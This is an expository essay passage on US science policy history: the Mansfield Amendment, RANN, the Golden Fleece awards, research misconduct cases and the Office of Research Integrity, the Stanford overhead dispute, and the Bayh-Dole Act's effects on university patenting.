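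So both studies could be right. Someone who wants a better missile within ten years should mostly fund work on known problems, as Hindsight suggests, and someone who hopes for wholly new products in thirty years has good reason to fund undirected research. But neither study shows how much to spend on each kind of research. Both started from successes and worked backwards, so neither counted the research that led nowhere. Hindsight's staff had hoped to produce an index of the value gained per dollar of research, but had not managed it by the final report. Isenson noted that the value of any one advance was hard to isolate, because the same advance often served many systems and a weapon's value came from combining its parts. Better evidence would also have been expensive. Hindsight took about 40 person-years of work, and *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*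 gives the labour involved as a main reason agencies make little use of such studies.

### The Mansfield Amendment

By 1969 the Vietnam War had made military research on campus a political issue. Section 203 of that year's defence authorisation act barred the Defense Department from spending its fiscal 1970 money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

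Mansfield wanted a civilian agency, rather than the military, to fund university science. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported in February 1970 that he objected to the military spending $311 million on academic basic research when the National Science Foundation had $277 million. He suggested cutting military funding to no more than a quarter of the Foundation's by mid-1971. Congress could then give the Foundation more money to make up the difference, or let the total shrink, which he said would be no national calamity. His amendment could cut military funding but did not provide money to replace it.

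The department first replied that it already funded only relevant research and expected no new kind of review. This was true if relevance was read broadly. The department's own advisers on the Defense Science Board, in a task force on basic research set up in 1967, had said that relevance "must be broadly interpreted" and had recommended that funding grow by 8 to 10 percent a year after inflation. Donald MacArthur, a deputy director of defence research, told Physics Today that the department had no basic research at all by the Foundation's definition, which was knowledge for its own sake. He said it was very difficult to connect a project with a military function in one step, but that he could do it in three. A study of how electrons move through a crystal, for instance, might lead to a better detector, then to a better night sight, and then to something an infantry commander would recognise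 as useful. Almost all physics would pass a test that allowed three steps, but the phrase "direct and apparent" seems to allow only one.

John Foster, who by then held Brown's old post, made a better argument against moving the work to the Foundation. He told Mansfield that staff at military laboratories needed to talk directly to the researchers so that they could use results early and adjust the programme. He argued that the Foundation would be an ineffective middleman unless its staff attended military briefings and visited military laboratories. He also said that Mansfield's $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified.

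After Mansfield complained that the department was ignoring Congress, the deputy secretary, David Packard, ordered project managers to write a plain statement of each project's purpose and military relevance. He also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal cases. The Academy declined to judge projects by their relevance to a mission instead of their scientific merit. University scientists worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep the money, they might have to defend it to militant students who had heard them call it pure.

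### What the services dropped

At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined how the department had applied the rule. According to its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the three services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434, or between 6 and 7 percent. Of those, 220 were drawing on that year's money, for a total of $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the $379 million available for research. The long-run loss was larger because the services paid for projects in yearly instalments. The Air Force dropped 72 projects that cost $3.9 million in 1970 and had received nearly $19 million before that.

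Some of the choices look odd. The Navy had spent 14 years and $256,000 on preventing tooth decay, but decided that the work was not directly relevant because most sailors do not stay in the service for long. The Army ended 15 years of support for a project in mathematical theory. The Air Force gave up a study of violent social protest, which it considered more relevant to the State Department. It also gave up 26 projects in nuclear physics, which it thought belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA.

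The department had set no common standard, and an official in Foster's office told GAO that there should not be one. The results depended heavily on the reviewer. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had disqualified. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 physics projects, and its final reviewers rejected 47. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded longer-range work for the department, read the law more broadly and disqualified nothing. GAO questioned several of its projects, including one involving nearly $9.6 million for computer methods in behavioural science, a task that the law already gave to the National Science Foundation. The auditors thought that guidance from above would have made decisions better and more uniform. Guidance might have made them more uniform, but nobody could specify how many steps a "direct" relationship allows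 without first deciding what the military should fund.

Section 203 also gets some of the blame for cuts that had other causes. The department's budget for basic and applied research was already falling by 13 to 15 percent that year. In *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (Physics Today, July 1970), an assistant secretary of the Air Force explained that the projects of doubtful relevance were worth far less than the amount the Air Force had to cut anyway. The Air Force had used the section mainly to choose what to cut. It had also applied the relevance test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover.

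### A weaker rule

The section in its original form lasted one year. The House Armed Services Committee called it "fraught with danger" for research that the country would need in five to ten years, and in May 1970 the House voted to drop it. The Senate wanted to keep it. Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* reports that under the compromise for fiscal 1971, a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Mansfield said this was worse than having no amendment, because Congress had handed the decision to the department it was trying to restrain. The same act stopped research grants to colleges that barred military recruiters, a condition based on how a university treated the armed forces rather than on the content of its research.

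It is hard to tell how much the work itself changed. More than nine in ten projects passed the original test, and a manager who had to add a paragraph on military relevance could often do so without altering the experiment. But GAO, which counted the projects that the services ended, could not count the proposals that scientists decided not to send or rewrote with a military reader in mind. If people took the rule seriously, those changes would be its main effect.

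The effect on who paid is clearer. Carl York, of the White House Office of Science and Technology, told physicists in November 1970 that the Foundation's budget had risen by $16.2 million in a year while the other three agencies that supported university physics had cut $51.3 million. He thought the main causes were the wish for a balanced budget and a shift in national goals towards the quality of life. Mansfield had imagined that civilian money might replace military money, but most of the lost funding for physics was not replaced.

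### Research Applied to National Needs

The National Science Foundation was also under pressure to show that its work was relevant to everyday problems. Congress had amended the foundation's founding act in 1968 to let it support applied research, and in 1971 the foundation started a programme called Research Applied to National Needs (RANN). RANN funded work on problems including solar energy, pollution and earthquake damage. Its managers chose the problems first and then looked for researchers, often from several disciplines, and they expected applicants to say who would use the results. A grant for earthquake engineering, for example, might involve the officials who write building codes.

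RANN was much closer to Harley Kilgore's 1940s plan to organise research around public needs than to Bush's plan. But it ran alongside the Foundation's ordinary grants, so a geneticist or an astronomer could still apply as before. Many academic scientists still disliked it because they feared it would take money from basic research and lower the standard of what the Foundation supported. A new federal energy agency took over much of RANN's energy research in 1975, and the Foundation ended RANN as a separate programme a few years later. Parts of it, notably the earthquake work, survived under other names. The Senate returned to the idea in 1993 under the name "strategic research".

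### The Golden Fleece

In March 1975 William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, announced the first of his Golden Fleece awards for wasteful government spending. It went to the National Science Foundation for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Proxmire gave an award every month until he left the Senate, and many had nothing to do with research. The scientists he targeted took him seriously because he chaired the appropriations subcommittee that handled the Foundation's budget.

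Research that met Mansfield's test of relevance to the agency funding it could still fail Proxmire's, which was whether it sounded worthwhile to a taxpayer. In April 1975 Proxmire gave an award to the Foundation, NASA and the Office of Naval Research for supporting Ronald Hutchinson, who studied aggression in monkeys by measuring how they clenched their jaws. Proxmire presented the work as an obvious waste, but NASA and the Navy wanted to know how people would behave when confined for long periods in spacecraft and under the sea. Hutchinson sued for libel. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection for speech in Congress did not cover Proxmire's newsletters and press releases, and Proxmire later settled the case.

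Ridicule of this kind can expose a bad project, but it favors research with a sensible title, and a short description is weak evidence of a study's worth. The ridicule did not formally change peer review. A more serious threat came that same spring, when the House passed an amendment by Robert Bauman, a Maryland Republican, that would have let Congress veto individual Foundation grants. Neither Mansfield nor Kilgore had asked for elected politicians to have the final say on particular experiments. House and Senate negotiators removed the amendment.

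### Britain's customers and contractors

Britain stated the customer's view more openly than the United States did. Lord Rothschild, a zoologist and former head of research at Shell who ran the British government's central policy staff, proposed in a 1971 report that government departments should act as customers for applied research. A department would say what it wanted, a laboratory or research council would do the work if it could, and the department would pay. He exempted basic research, but he thought the research councils, the bodies through which scientists distributed public money, did a good deal of applied work, so he proposed moving part of their budgets to the ministries. Many scientists protested, but the government adopted most of the plan in 1972. It worked less well in medicine. The health departments found it hard to be expert customers, so even with contracts they still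 had the principal-agent problem of knowing less than the researchers they paid, and by 1981 they had returned the money to the Medical Research Council.

### The clause that changed

The demand for relevance mainly changed one term of the social contract for science, the promise of benefits. Scientists with military funding or a RANN grant now had to name a benefit and a beneficiary before starting, whereas earlier they had only needed to say that benefits would come. This narrowed their choice of problems somewhat, though a broad enough reading of "relevant" restored much of that freedom.

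The demand for relevance left scientists' self-government almost entirely intact. Scientists still reviewed each other's proposals, and universities still ran their own laboratories. Neither Section 203 nor RANN required anyone to check after five years whether the promised use had appeared, and neither added a check on whether the results were true. A researcher who fabricated data could satisfy Packard's directive as easily as an honest one, as long as the project manager could describe a military use for the work.

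## Misconduct cases and the end of self-regulation

Until the 1980s the federal government had no central office to deal with scientists who faked results in research it funded. It relied on universities, journals and other scientists to catch them. Congress began to doubt this arrangement after a series of fraud cases in medical research. By the early 1990s a federal office was investigating individual scientists, and auditors were examining Stanford University's accounts.

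### Merton's norms

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known explanation of why scientists could police themselves. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold each other to:

- universalism: they judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it
- communism, by which he meant common ownership: findings belong to everyone, so scientists must publish them
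- disinterestedness: scientific institutions discourage them from making false claims for private gain
- organised scepticism: they suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence.

Merton wrote of "the virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science". He saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He thought they behaved well mainly because fellow experts could check their results, a form of "rigorous policing", and partly because they had absorbed the norms of science and would feel uneasy breaking them.

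Merton did not count how often scientists checked each other. The annals of science record only the frauds that somebody discovered, so a short list could mean that few scientists cheat or that few get caught.

### The cases of 1980 and the Gore hearing

About twelve cases of research misconduct became public in the United States between 1974 and 1981, according to *The Beginning*, a short history by the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office that now oversees such cases. In 1974, for instance, William Summerlin of the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York coloured patches on white mice with a pen to make them look like successful skin grafts.

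*Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold, 1993) describes four cases at leading medical research centres that made headlines in 1980. Elias Alsabti, who had invented his medical credentials, allegedly plagiarised almost 60 papers while working at half a dozen centres. Marc Strauss of Boston University allegedly falsified records to qualify patients for clinical trials. Vijay Soman of Yale allegedly made up data and copied from a rival's paper. John Long of Massachusetts General Hospital admitted making up data in his research on Hodgkin's disease.

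Albert Gore, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, held a House hearing on the cases in 1981. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, testified that the press had "grossly exaggerated" the problem. He said that misconduct would inevitably be detected because science worked in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Gore replied that the problem persisted partly because senior scientists were reluctant to take it seriously.

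Handler was hard to prove wrong, because he could count every exposed fraud as a success for the system. But Alsabti allegedly plagiarized dozens of papers, and a system that eventually catches people can still let them do a lot of damage first. Gore's committee decided to wait. It had no legislative authority over the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in question and said it was already acting.

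The case of John Darsee, a cardiology researcher who made up data at Emory and Harvard, was a more direct test of whether scientists checked each other. Walter Stewart and Ned Feder of NIH studied 18 papers, 88 abstracts and three book chapters that Darsee had written with colleagues, looking for problems that his co-authors, referees and editors could have noticed. They concluded that these people had not been vigilant and that misconduct might be more common than most scientists believed. Patricia Woolf, who testified about the study to a House task force in 1986, said it did not show how common misconduct was. She also worried that threats of libel suits had kept the study out of print. *Nature* finally published a revised version in January 1987.

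### Congress steps in

In the Health Research Extension Act of 1985, Congress first required any institution applying for health research money to set up a process for reviewing reports of fraud and to tell the government about any substantial investigation. President Reagan vetoed the bill, complaining of "undue political control" over research decisions, but Congress overrode him. Congress borrowed the idea from the local boards that review experiments on human subjects. Universities still did the investigating, so the Act kept self-regulation but required written rules for it.

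The government took until August 1989 to issue the final regulation. In 1988 the health department's inspector general reported that only 22 percent of the institutions with grants had adopted procedures, although NIH pointed out that these institutions received 88 percent of the money. He recommended putting investigations under a body independent of the agencies that funded research. James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, strongly opposed this.

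John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had more power over NIH than Gore because his committee wrote its legislation. After hearings in 1988, he and Henry Waxman of California circulated a draft bill for an office that could investigate allegations itself and audit research data at random. Robert Rosenzweig, the head of the main association of research universities, said the bill would have been "a calamity for the science community". Dingell and Waxman never introduced it. In March 1989 the health department set up an Office of Scientific Integrity inside NIH, where Wyngaarden wanted investigations to stay, and a second office outside NIH to review the first office's work.

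### The Baltimore case

Dingell's hearings concentrated on a paper in the April 1986 issue of the journal *Cell*. It reported that when mice were given an antibody gene from another strain, their own genes often produced antibodies resembling those of the inserted gene. The work came from two MIT laboratories. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, ran the one responsible for the molecular biology, and Thereza Imanishi-Kari ran the one that tested the antibodies.

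*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), a decision by the health department's Departmental Appeals Board, recounts what followed. In May 1986 Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 pages in a colleague's notebook that seemed inconsistent with the paper. She took the pages to immunologists she knew but did not allege fraud. Two of them met Imanishi-Kari twice and were satisfied with her explanations. Herman Eisen, a professor at MIT, then looked into O'Toole's concerns and decided that such disputes were "not uncommon in science" and that more research would settle this one. NIH appointed three scientists, who found errors that needed correcting but no evidence of fraud.

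Dingell was not satisfied and asked the Secret Service to examine the laboratory's notebooks. In May 1990 its examiners told his subcommittee that up to a third of the printouts from a radiation counter in one notebook did not come from the dates claimed. Gold notes that nobody challenged this evidence at the hearing, because Imanishi-Kari had declined to testify and nobody there could question the examiners for her. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Baltimore, who had defended her, resigned as president of Rockefeller University in 1991. In October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity, which had replaced the two earlier offices, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. It proposed to bar her from federal grants for ten years.

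Imanishi-Kari appealed. The hearing opened in June 1995, nine years after O'Toole found the pages, and she was able to cross-examine the witnesses against her for the first time. Two members of the Board and an independent scientist sat for six weeks and examined more than 70 laboratory notebooks. In June 1996 they decided that the Office had not proved any of its charges.

The panel gave several reasons. Most of the data in question had not appeared in the paper, and much of it would not have helped the paper's case. One of the Office's own experts testified that people who fake experiments tend to produce results that are too neat, but many of these results were messy or bizarre. The Secret Service had assumed that the notebook was a chronological record, but Imanishi-Kari had put it together later from pages she had organised over several months. The Office also relied on a statistical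 analysis, but one of its two statisticians said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

The panel acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out misconduct. It also called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts", some of which nobody had pointed out in ten years. It blamed the authors, the journal's reviewers and editors, and those who had read the draft, including O'Toole.

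Each side thought the case supported its view of self-regulation. *Was Rep. John Dingell's investigation of scientific fraud unjustified* presents the continuing dispute in two opposing essays. One side holds that Dingell abused the power of Congress and made an objective scientific inquiry harder, while the other holds that he was right to step in because peer review and self-regulation cannot by themselves protect the integrity of science. O'Toole, who had trouble finding another research job, told Dingell's subcommittee that the mistake had surprised her less than "the universal attitude that it didn't have to be corrected". Baltimore thought that she should have stopped after two reviews by other scientists went against her.

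The scientists who first looked into the case needed only a few meetings to reach the same view of Imanishi-Kari's honesty that the appeal panel reached ten years later. They did much worse at finding the errors in the paper. Imanishi-Kari had offered to let investigators repeat the disputed experiments in her laboratory, but as far as the panel knew, nobody accepted. Repeating them would have been the kind of check Merton's argument relied on.

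### From investigator to overseer

Scientists thought the first office was unfair as well as overzealous. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) reports that Bernadine Healy, who followed Wyngaarden at NIH, publicly doubted the office's fairness and objectivity. James Abbs, a neurophysiologist at the University of Wisconsin, sued to stop its investigation of him. He argued that the office had denied him due process and never properly published its procedures. A district judge agreed about the procedures, but an appeals court set the ruling aside.

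The health department merged its two offices into the Office of Research Integrity in 1992, outside NIH, and Congress made it independent within the department the next year. Accused scientists gained the right to a hearing with a lawyer, and the Board required the Office to prove that they had intended to break the standards of their time. The Board overturned findings against two other scientists in 1993, and the Office dropped its charges against the prominent AIDS researcher Robert Gallo.

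The Office stopped doing investigations in 1999. Universities now carry them out, and the department's inspector general does any fact-finding the federal government needs. The Office reviews universities' findings and promotes training in research ethics.

The federal government adopted a common definition of misconduct in December 2000. It covers three acts, whether someone commits them in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research:

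- fabrication: making up data or results
- falsification: manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record does not accurately represent the research
- plagiarism: taking another person's ideas, methods, results or words without giving credit.

To count as misconduct, an act must depart significantly from what researchers in the field accept, and the person must have done it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Investigators must show that misconduct more likely than not occurred. A chemist who drops two measurements to hide a failed experiment commits falsification, but one who mislabels a table by accident does not.

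The definition covers fewer acts than the health department's 1989 rule, which also included "other practices" that seriously deviated from accepted ones. It is broader than the charge against Imanishi-Kari in that reckless acts can also count. The Office of Research Integrity issued a revised rule for health research in September 2024, which keeps the same three acts at the centre of the definition. Institutions have had to follow it since January 2026.

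### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often scientists commit misconduct. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine report that 174 institutions told the Office of 432 allegations between 1991 and 1996. The Office's investigations from 1993 to 1997 found misconduct in 76 cases and none in 74. From June 1992 to the end of 2001 it made 125 findings of misconduct, or about 13 a year. NIH was supporting about 24,000 grants when King discussed the early cases in *Is the Office of Scientific Integrity Too Zealous?* At that number, the rate is roughly one finding a year for every 1,800 grants.

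These counts leave out scientists whom nobody reported. When Daniele Fanelli pooled anonymous surveys of scientists in 2009, about 2 percent admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. The surveys asked about more than one year of work, and a single grant can employ several researchers, so comparing the survey figure with the counts does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that a cheat is caught. That chance matters a great deal to the case for self-regulation, and neither Handler nor Dingell knew it.

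### Stanford's overhead

Dingell also investigated whether universities charged the government honestly. A federal grant pays a project's direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, plus a percentage of that amount for indirect costs, or overhead, such as heating, libraries and administration. The government limited the overhead rate to 20 percent until 1966. Stanford's rate rose from 58 percent in 1980 to 74 percent by 1990.

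Paul Biddle, the Office of Naval Research's representative at Stanford, alleged in 1990 that the university had overcharged the government by about $200 million during the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), his accusations might have had no effect if he had not taken them to Dingell. Dingell's staff found that the government had helped pay for a yacht with a Jacuzzi and for a cedar closet, antique urns and $7,000 of linens at the home of Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy.

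In 1991 Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office told Dingell's subcommittee, in testimony titled *Federally Sponsored Research*, that his office had found more than $3.6 million in improper costs in Stanford's accounts, almost $1 million of which the university had charged to the government. But he thought that the formulas for dividing costs between research and the university's other activities could produce much larger overcharges. To work out how much of its utility bill to assign to research, Stanford took readings from 10 buildings, most of them used mainly for research, and applied the results to all 660 on campus. Its library formula assigned over $7 million more to research in one year than the standard method would have.

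The Navy had accepted these formulas in about 90 written agreements without the audits and legal reviews that its own rules required, so the government had largely failed to use its system for checking Stanford's costs. Other universities had also made improper charges. The Harvard Crimson reported that 17 schools had admitted them.

The Navy's investigators also found overbilling but called Biddle's methods "judgmental and speculative", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Says Stanford Overbilled U.S. but Rejects $200-Million Estimate*. Kennedy announced his resignation, and Stanford paid back about $2 million. The dispute over the formulas ended in October 1994. According to the Stanford University News Service (1994), the university paid a further $1.2 million, and the government accepted that the agreements had been valid and that it had no fraud claim against Stanford.

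By then Stanford had spent over $25 million on outside accountants and consultants, about eight times what it paid back. This comparison leaves out what the government saved by cancelling the agreements in 1991 and paying Stanford a lower rate, as well as the cost of the government's own auditors, as many as 30 of whom had worked on Stanford's books at one time. Checking was clearly expensive, as the principal-agent analysis predicts. Congress then limited how much all universities could recover for administration. *Technically Allowed* (2019) links this limit to a shift in federal priorities from defence research to reducing the deficit. A cap costs less to enforce than an audit, but it also applied to universities that had billed honestly.

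### Collaborative assurance

Guston argued in Issues in Science and Technology that the Office of Research Integrity and technology transfer offices, which help researchers patent and license their inventions, ended the social contract for science by replacing trust with monitoring and incentives. He calls such bodies boundary organisations because they sit between politics and science, employ both scientists and non-scientists, and produce something each side wants. The Office of Research Integrity gives politicians some assurance that researchers are honest and protects researchers from politicians who might otherwise investigate them directly. He calls this joint work "collaborative assurance".

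The Baltimore case supports Guston's view that scientists needed such protection, since a congressional subcommittee had the Secret Service examine laboratory notebooks. But the early offices were hardly collaborative. Scientists sued them, appealed against their findings and compared their investigators to the Keystone Cops. Guston's term fits the Office much better after 1999, when it had stopped investigating and mostly helped universities run their own investigations.

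Monitoring does not normally end a contract. A homeowner who sends an inspector to a building site still has a contract with the builder. Guston says monitoring ended the contract with science because he defines that contract by the trust that monitoring replaced. Brooks defines it as an exchange in which scientists provide public benefits in return for money and self-government. By that definition, the government only amended it. Universities still investigated their own staff, and the federal definition of misconduct still depended on what researchers in the field accept. But universities had lost the freedom to handle accusations privately, and the government could step in if a university failed to act.

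Guston wanted to extend collaborative assurance to the science that governments use to make policy, so that officials could trust it to be free of ideology. Federal agencies later created their own system of scientific integrity policies and officials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Envisioning Federal Scientific Integrity as a Tool to Protect Democracy* argues that the second Trump administration has shown how vulnerable this system is to an administration with no interest in respecting it. The Office of Research Integrity has a similar weakness, because it is part of a department whose head the President appoints.

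## Patents and commercial return under the Bayh-Dole Act

Congress changed one term of the social contract, the promise of benefits, with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Vannevar Bush had said that basic research would eventually produce useful results, and he had mostly left companies to find them. The act let universities own the inventions their scientists made with federal money and license them to companies. A university could then cite its patents, licences and start-up companies as evidence of what taxpayers had bought. These are easier to count than the diffuse benefits Bush had in mind, but they include only results that a company will pay for.

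### Productivity and the unused patents

American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from the end of the Second World War until 1973, then by little more than 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Many politicians thought the country was still good at discovery but had become slow at turning discoveries into products.

At a congressional hearing on small business in the late 1970s, the consultant Aaron Gellman said that research and development typically made up only about 10 percent of the cost of an innovation, so a company that licensed a discovery still had most of the spending ahead of it. If a $1 million discovery costs another $9 million to develop, and rivals can copy the finished product, each company would rather let another go first. An exclusive patent licence addresses this problem by giving the company the right to keep rivals from copying the product. Gellman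 thought patents mattered little to large firms but a good deal to small ones, whose investors found them reassuring.

Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act complained that the government was wasting the patents it owned. It held about 28,000 (Woodson 2026, *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*) and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them (Liotta 2026, *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends*).

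The figures come from a 1976 federal inventory, and they are poor evidence about universities. In 1996 the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out that many of the patents came from work for the Defense Department, which usually let contractors keep the rights if they wanted them. The government was left with inventions that the contractors had turned down. The health department, which paid for much more university research, had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23 percent.

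The health department from 1968 and the National Science Foundation from 1973 had agreements that let approved universities keep their patents. Woodson and Liotta are therefore also wrong to write as though the government owned every invention it had paid for. The universities still wanted a law because each agency had its own rules and the health department had begun to delay its decisions.

The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) reports in *Funding Recipients Keep Most Federally Funded Inventions, but Some Cited Reporting Challenges* (2026) that recipients were still declining to keep some inventions, about 21 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024.

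### How the Act works

The Act became law on 12 December 1980. It covered universities, other nonprofit bodies and small businesses. According to Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), a Senate aide said at the time that the bill would have had no chance if it had included large companies. President Reagan soon extended the policy to them by executive order, and Congress later confirmed this in a little-noticed amendment.

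Suppose a university chemist with a federal grant finds a compound that kills a parasite. She reports it to the university's technology transfer office, which decides whether to patent it, pays the lawyers, looks for a company to license it and collects the income. According to *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* in the National Law Review, the university must tell the funding agency within two months of her report. It then has two years to decide whether to take ownership, and another year to apply for a patent. These deadlines are shorter if she has already published, because publication starts a one-year limit on applying. The application must state that the government supported the work. The Act applies even if she had the idea before the grant began, as long as she first made it work under the grant.

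Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an invention still belongs first to the inventor, not the university. The Supreme Court held this in 2011, in a dispute between Stanford and the drug company Roche over an HIV test. Universities therefore require their researchers to sign over their rights.

A university must share royalties with the inventor and spend what remains, after costs, on research or education. The Act does not set the inventor's share. Stanford has traditionally kept 15 percent of the income for its licensing office and divided the rest equally between the inventor, the department and the school, which gives each about 28 percent of the total.

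The government keeps some rights too. It can use the invention for its own purposes without paying royalties, and it can ask the university to report what it is doing to get the invention used. A company with an exclusive licence to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to manufacture it substantially there, unless the agency waives the rule. The government can also "march in", which means requiring the owner to license the invention to somebody else, or granting the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) lists four grounds for this:

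- the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use
- the owner or its licensee is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need
- they are not meeting federal requirements for public use
- a licensee has broken the rule on domestic manufacture, or never agreed to it.

The march-in right is the main legal sanction for failing to try to put an invention to use. In practice, universities rely on their own licences, which usually set deadlines for development. A university official told GAO that the university ends a company's licence if the company fails to develop the invention, and may then license the invention to another company.

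The Stevenson-Wydler Act, which Congress passed two months earlier, made technology transfer part of the work of the government's own laboratories and required the larger ones to set up an office for it.

Bayh-Dole also gave the government a way to reward research without judging the results, because companies set the price when they license them. This licence income is the incentive side of what Guston calls collaborative assurance. But a mathematician whose theorem is widely used earns none of it.

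### From a grant to a licence

NIH and the National Science Foundation funded the research behind the most famous university licence. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to join a gene to a ring of bacterial DNA and have bacteria copy it. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, persuaded a reluctant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November 1974, a week before the one-year limit for filing after publication ran out.

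Stanford offered the method to any company that wanted it. A licence cost $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, plus royalties of 1 percent or less on sales of finished products. By the end of 1981, 73 companies had signed. Maryann Feldman and colleagues later counted 468 licensees, $35 billion in product sales and $255 million in licence income by the time the patents expired in 1997. The two universities divided this income, which was about 0.7 percent of sales.

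The Bayh-Dole Act played no part in this case, although people often cite the case in support of the Act. NIH had let Stanford keep the rights in 1978 under an existing agreement, and the first patent issued ten days before the Act became law. The companies also did not need a patent to interest them in the method. It was already in print, and a licence open to everyone protected no company from its rivals. The patent worked more like a small tax, paid to universities, on a discovery that industry would have used anyway.

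Liotta's own work is a better example of what the Act was for. His group at Emory University discovered an HIV drug with federal money, patented it and spent years looking for a company willing to pay for its development. More than a decade passed before regulators approved the drug. A company facing that much expense and risk would probably have insisted on exclusive rights. In 2005 Emory sold its future royalties for $525 million.

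### Whether the Act caused the increase

University patenting grew. Rebecca Henderson, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg found in 1998 that 28 universities received 96 patents in 1965, and more than 150 universities and related institutions received almost 1,500 in 1992. Spending on university research roughly tripled over the same period. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies for the Act, says in its release *New Report Shows $3.3 Trillion in U.S. Economic Output from Bayh-Dole Innovation* (2026) that annual patent filings on government-supported inventions have increased more than 70-fold since 1980.

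A rise in university patenting after 1980 does not show that the Act caused it. In 2001, David Mowery, Richard Nelson, Bhaven Sampat and Arvids Ziedonis examined records from Stanford, the University of California and Columbia. Stanford and California had licensed inventions for years, so a sudden change there after 1980 would have pointed to the Act. But the number of inventions reported by California researchers was already rising in the late 1970s, especially in biomedicine. Columbia was new to large-scale patenting, but it applied for its most valuable patent, on a way of putting genes into animal cells, in February 1980, before the Act passed.

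The four economists pointed to other causes, including the growth of federal money for biomedical research, the rise of biotechnology and a 1980 Supreme Court decision that allowed patents on living organisms. They concluded that university patenting and licensing would have grown without the Act, though it probably led inexperienced universities to start sooner. Evidence from three leading universities cannot measure the Act's effect on those newcomers, and because the law changed for every university at once, there was no comparison group.

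Norway provided a better test of a related question, how moving ownership from professors to universities affects start-ups and patents. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions. The government then gave ownership to the universities, and a professor typically kept a third of the income. In a 2018 paper, Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones compared university researchers' start-ups and patents before and after the change with those of similar people who worked elsewhere. They report that university start-ups and patents both fell by about half, and that measures of their quality fell too.

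This result counts against university ownership, but it does not show that the United States was better off before 1980, because Norway took ownership of inventions from professors, while Bayh-Dole mainly took it from the government. The result does support *Reconsidering the Bayh-Dole Act* (Kenney and Patton, 2009), which argues that university ownership is neither efficient nor good for getting inventions to market quickly. The paper proposes giving ownership to the inventor, or else making inventions freely available or open to any licensee.

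### Where the money goes

A few universities receive most licence income. Walter Valdivia of the Brookings Institution calculated in 2013 that eight universities had received half of all university licence income the year before, and 16 nearly three-quarters. About 130 universities had earned too little to cover their technology transfer staff and patent costs. In a survey reported in the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, 33 percent of respondents said they already had difficulty covering those costs.

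A university licensing office that loses money in most years may hope that one drug will make up the losses, so it has reason to bargain hard over every promising patent. *Revisiting Bayh-Dole* (2018) says that inventors and companies widely see these offices as "a frustrating barrier" to the products they are supposed to promote. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan conclude that universities often seem to handle patents in ways that work against commercialisation and are hard to explain except as a pursuit of revenue. Supporters answer that licence income was never the goal and that the gains appear in the wider economy.

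The Coalition puts those gains at "as much as" $3.3 trillion of gross output between 1996 and 2025, along with 7.6 million job-years. It also counts more than 19,000 start-ups and 17,000 new products since 2001. Palmer's (2026) headline on the study, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*, omits "as much as". The estimate comes from a model of how spending spreads through the economy, using universities' answers to a voluntary survey. Gross output counts the same value more than once, since it includes both a finished drug and the chemicals in it. The Coalition's figure for gross domestic product, which avoids this double counting, is about half as large.

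The estimate also includes economic activity that would have happened without the Act. Products made with the Cohen-Boyer method would count towards such a total, although companies would have used the method without a patent. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of the start-ups and drugs resulted from the Act.

### Fenced-off research tools

Merton held that scientific findings belong to everyone, and patents seem to conflict with this norm. Sampat (2003) notes that critics see university patenting as a "privatization" of academic research and a threat to the ethos of science. The problem is most serious for research tools that other scientists need for their experiments, such as a cell line or a strain of mouse.

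Harvard patented a mouse bred to develop cancer and licensed the patent exclusively to DuPont, which wanted a share in discoveries that other scientists made with the mouse. In the late 1990s, NIH negotiated easier terms for academic researchers. Fiona Murray and colleagues found that research with such mice grew and spread into new topics after that, which suggests that the restrictions had held it back.

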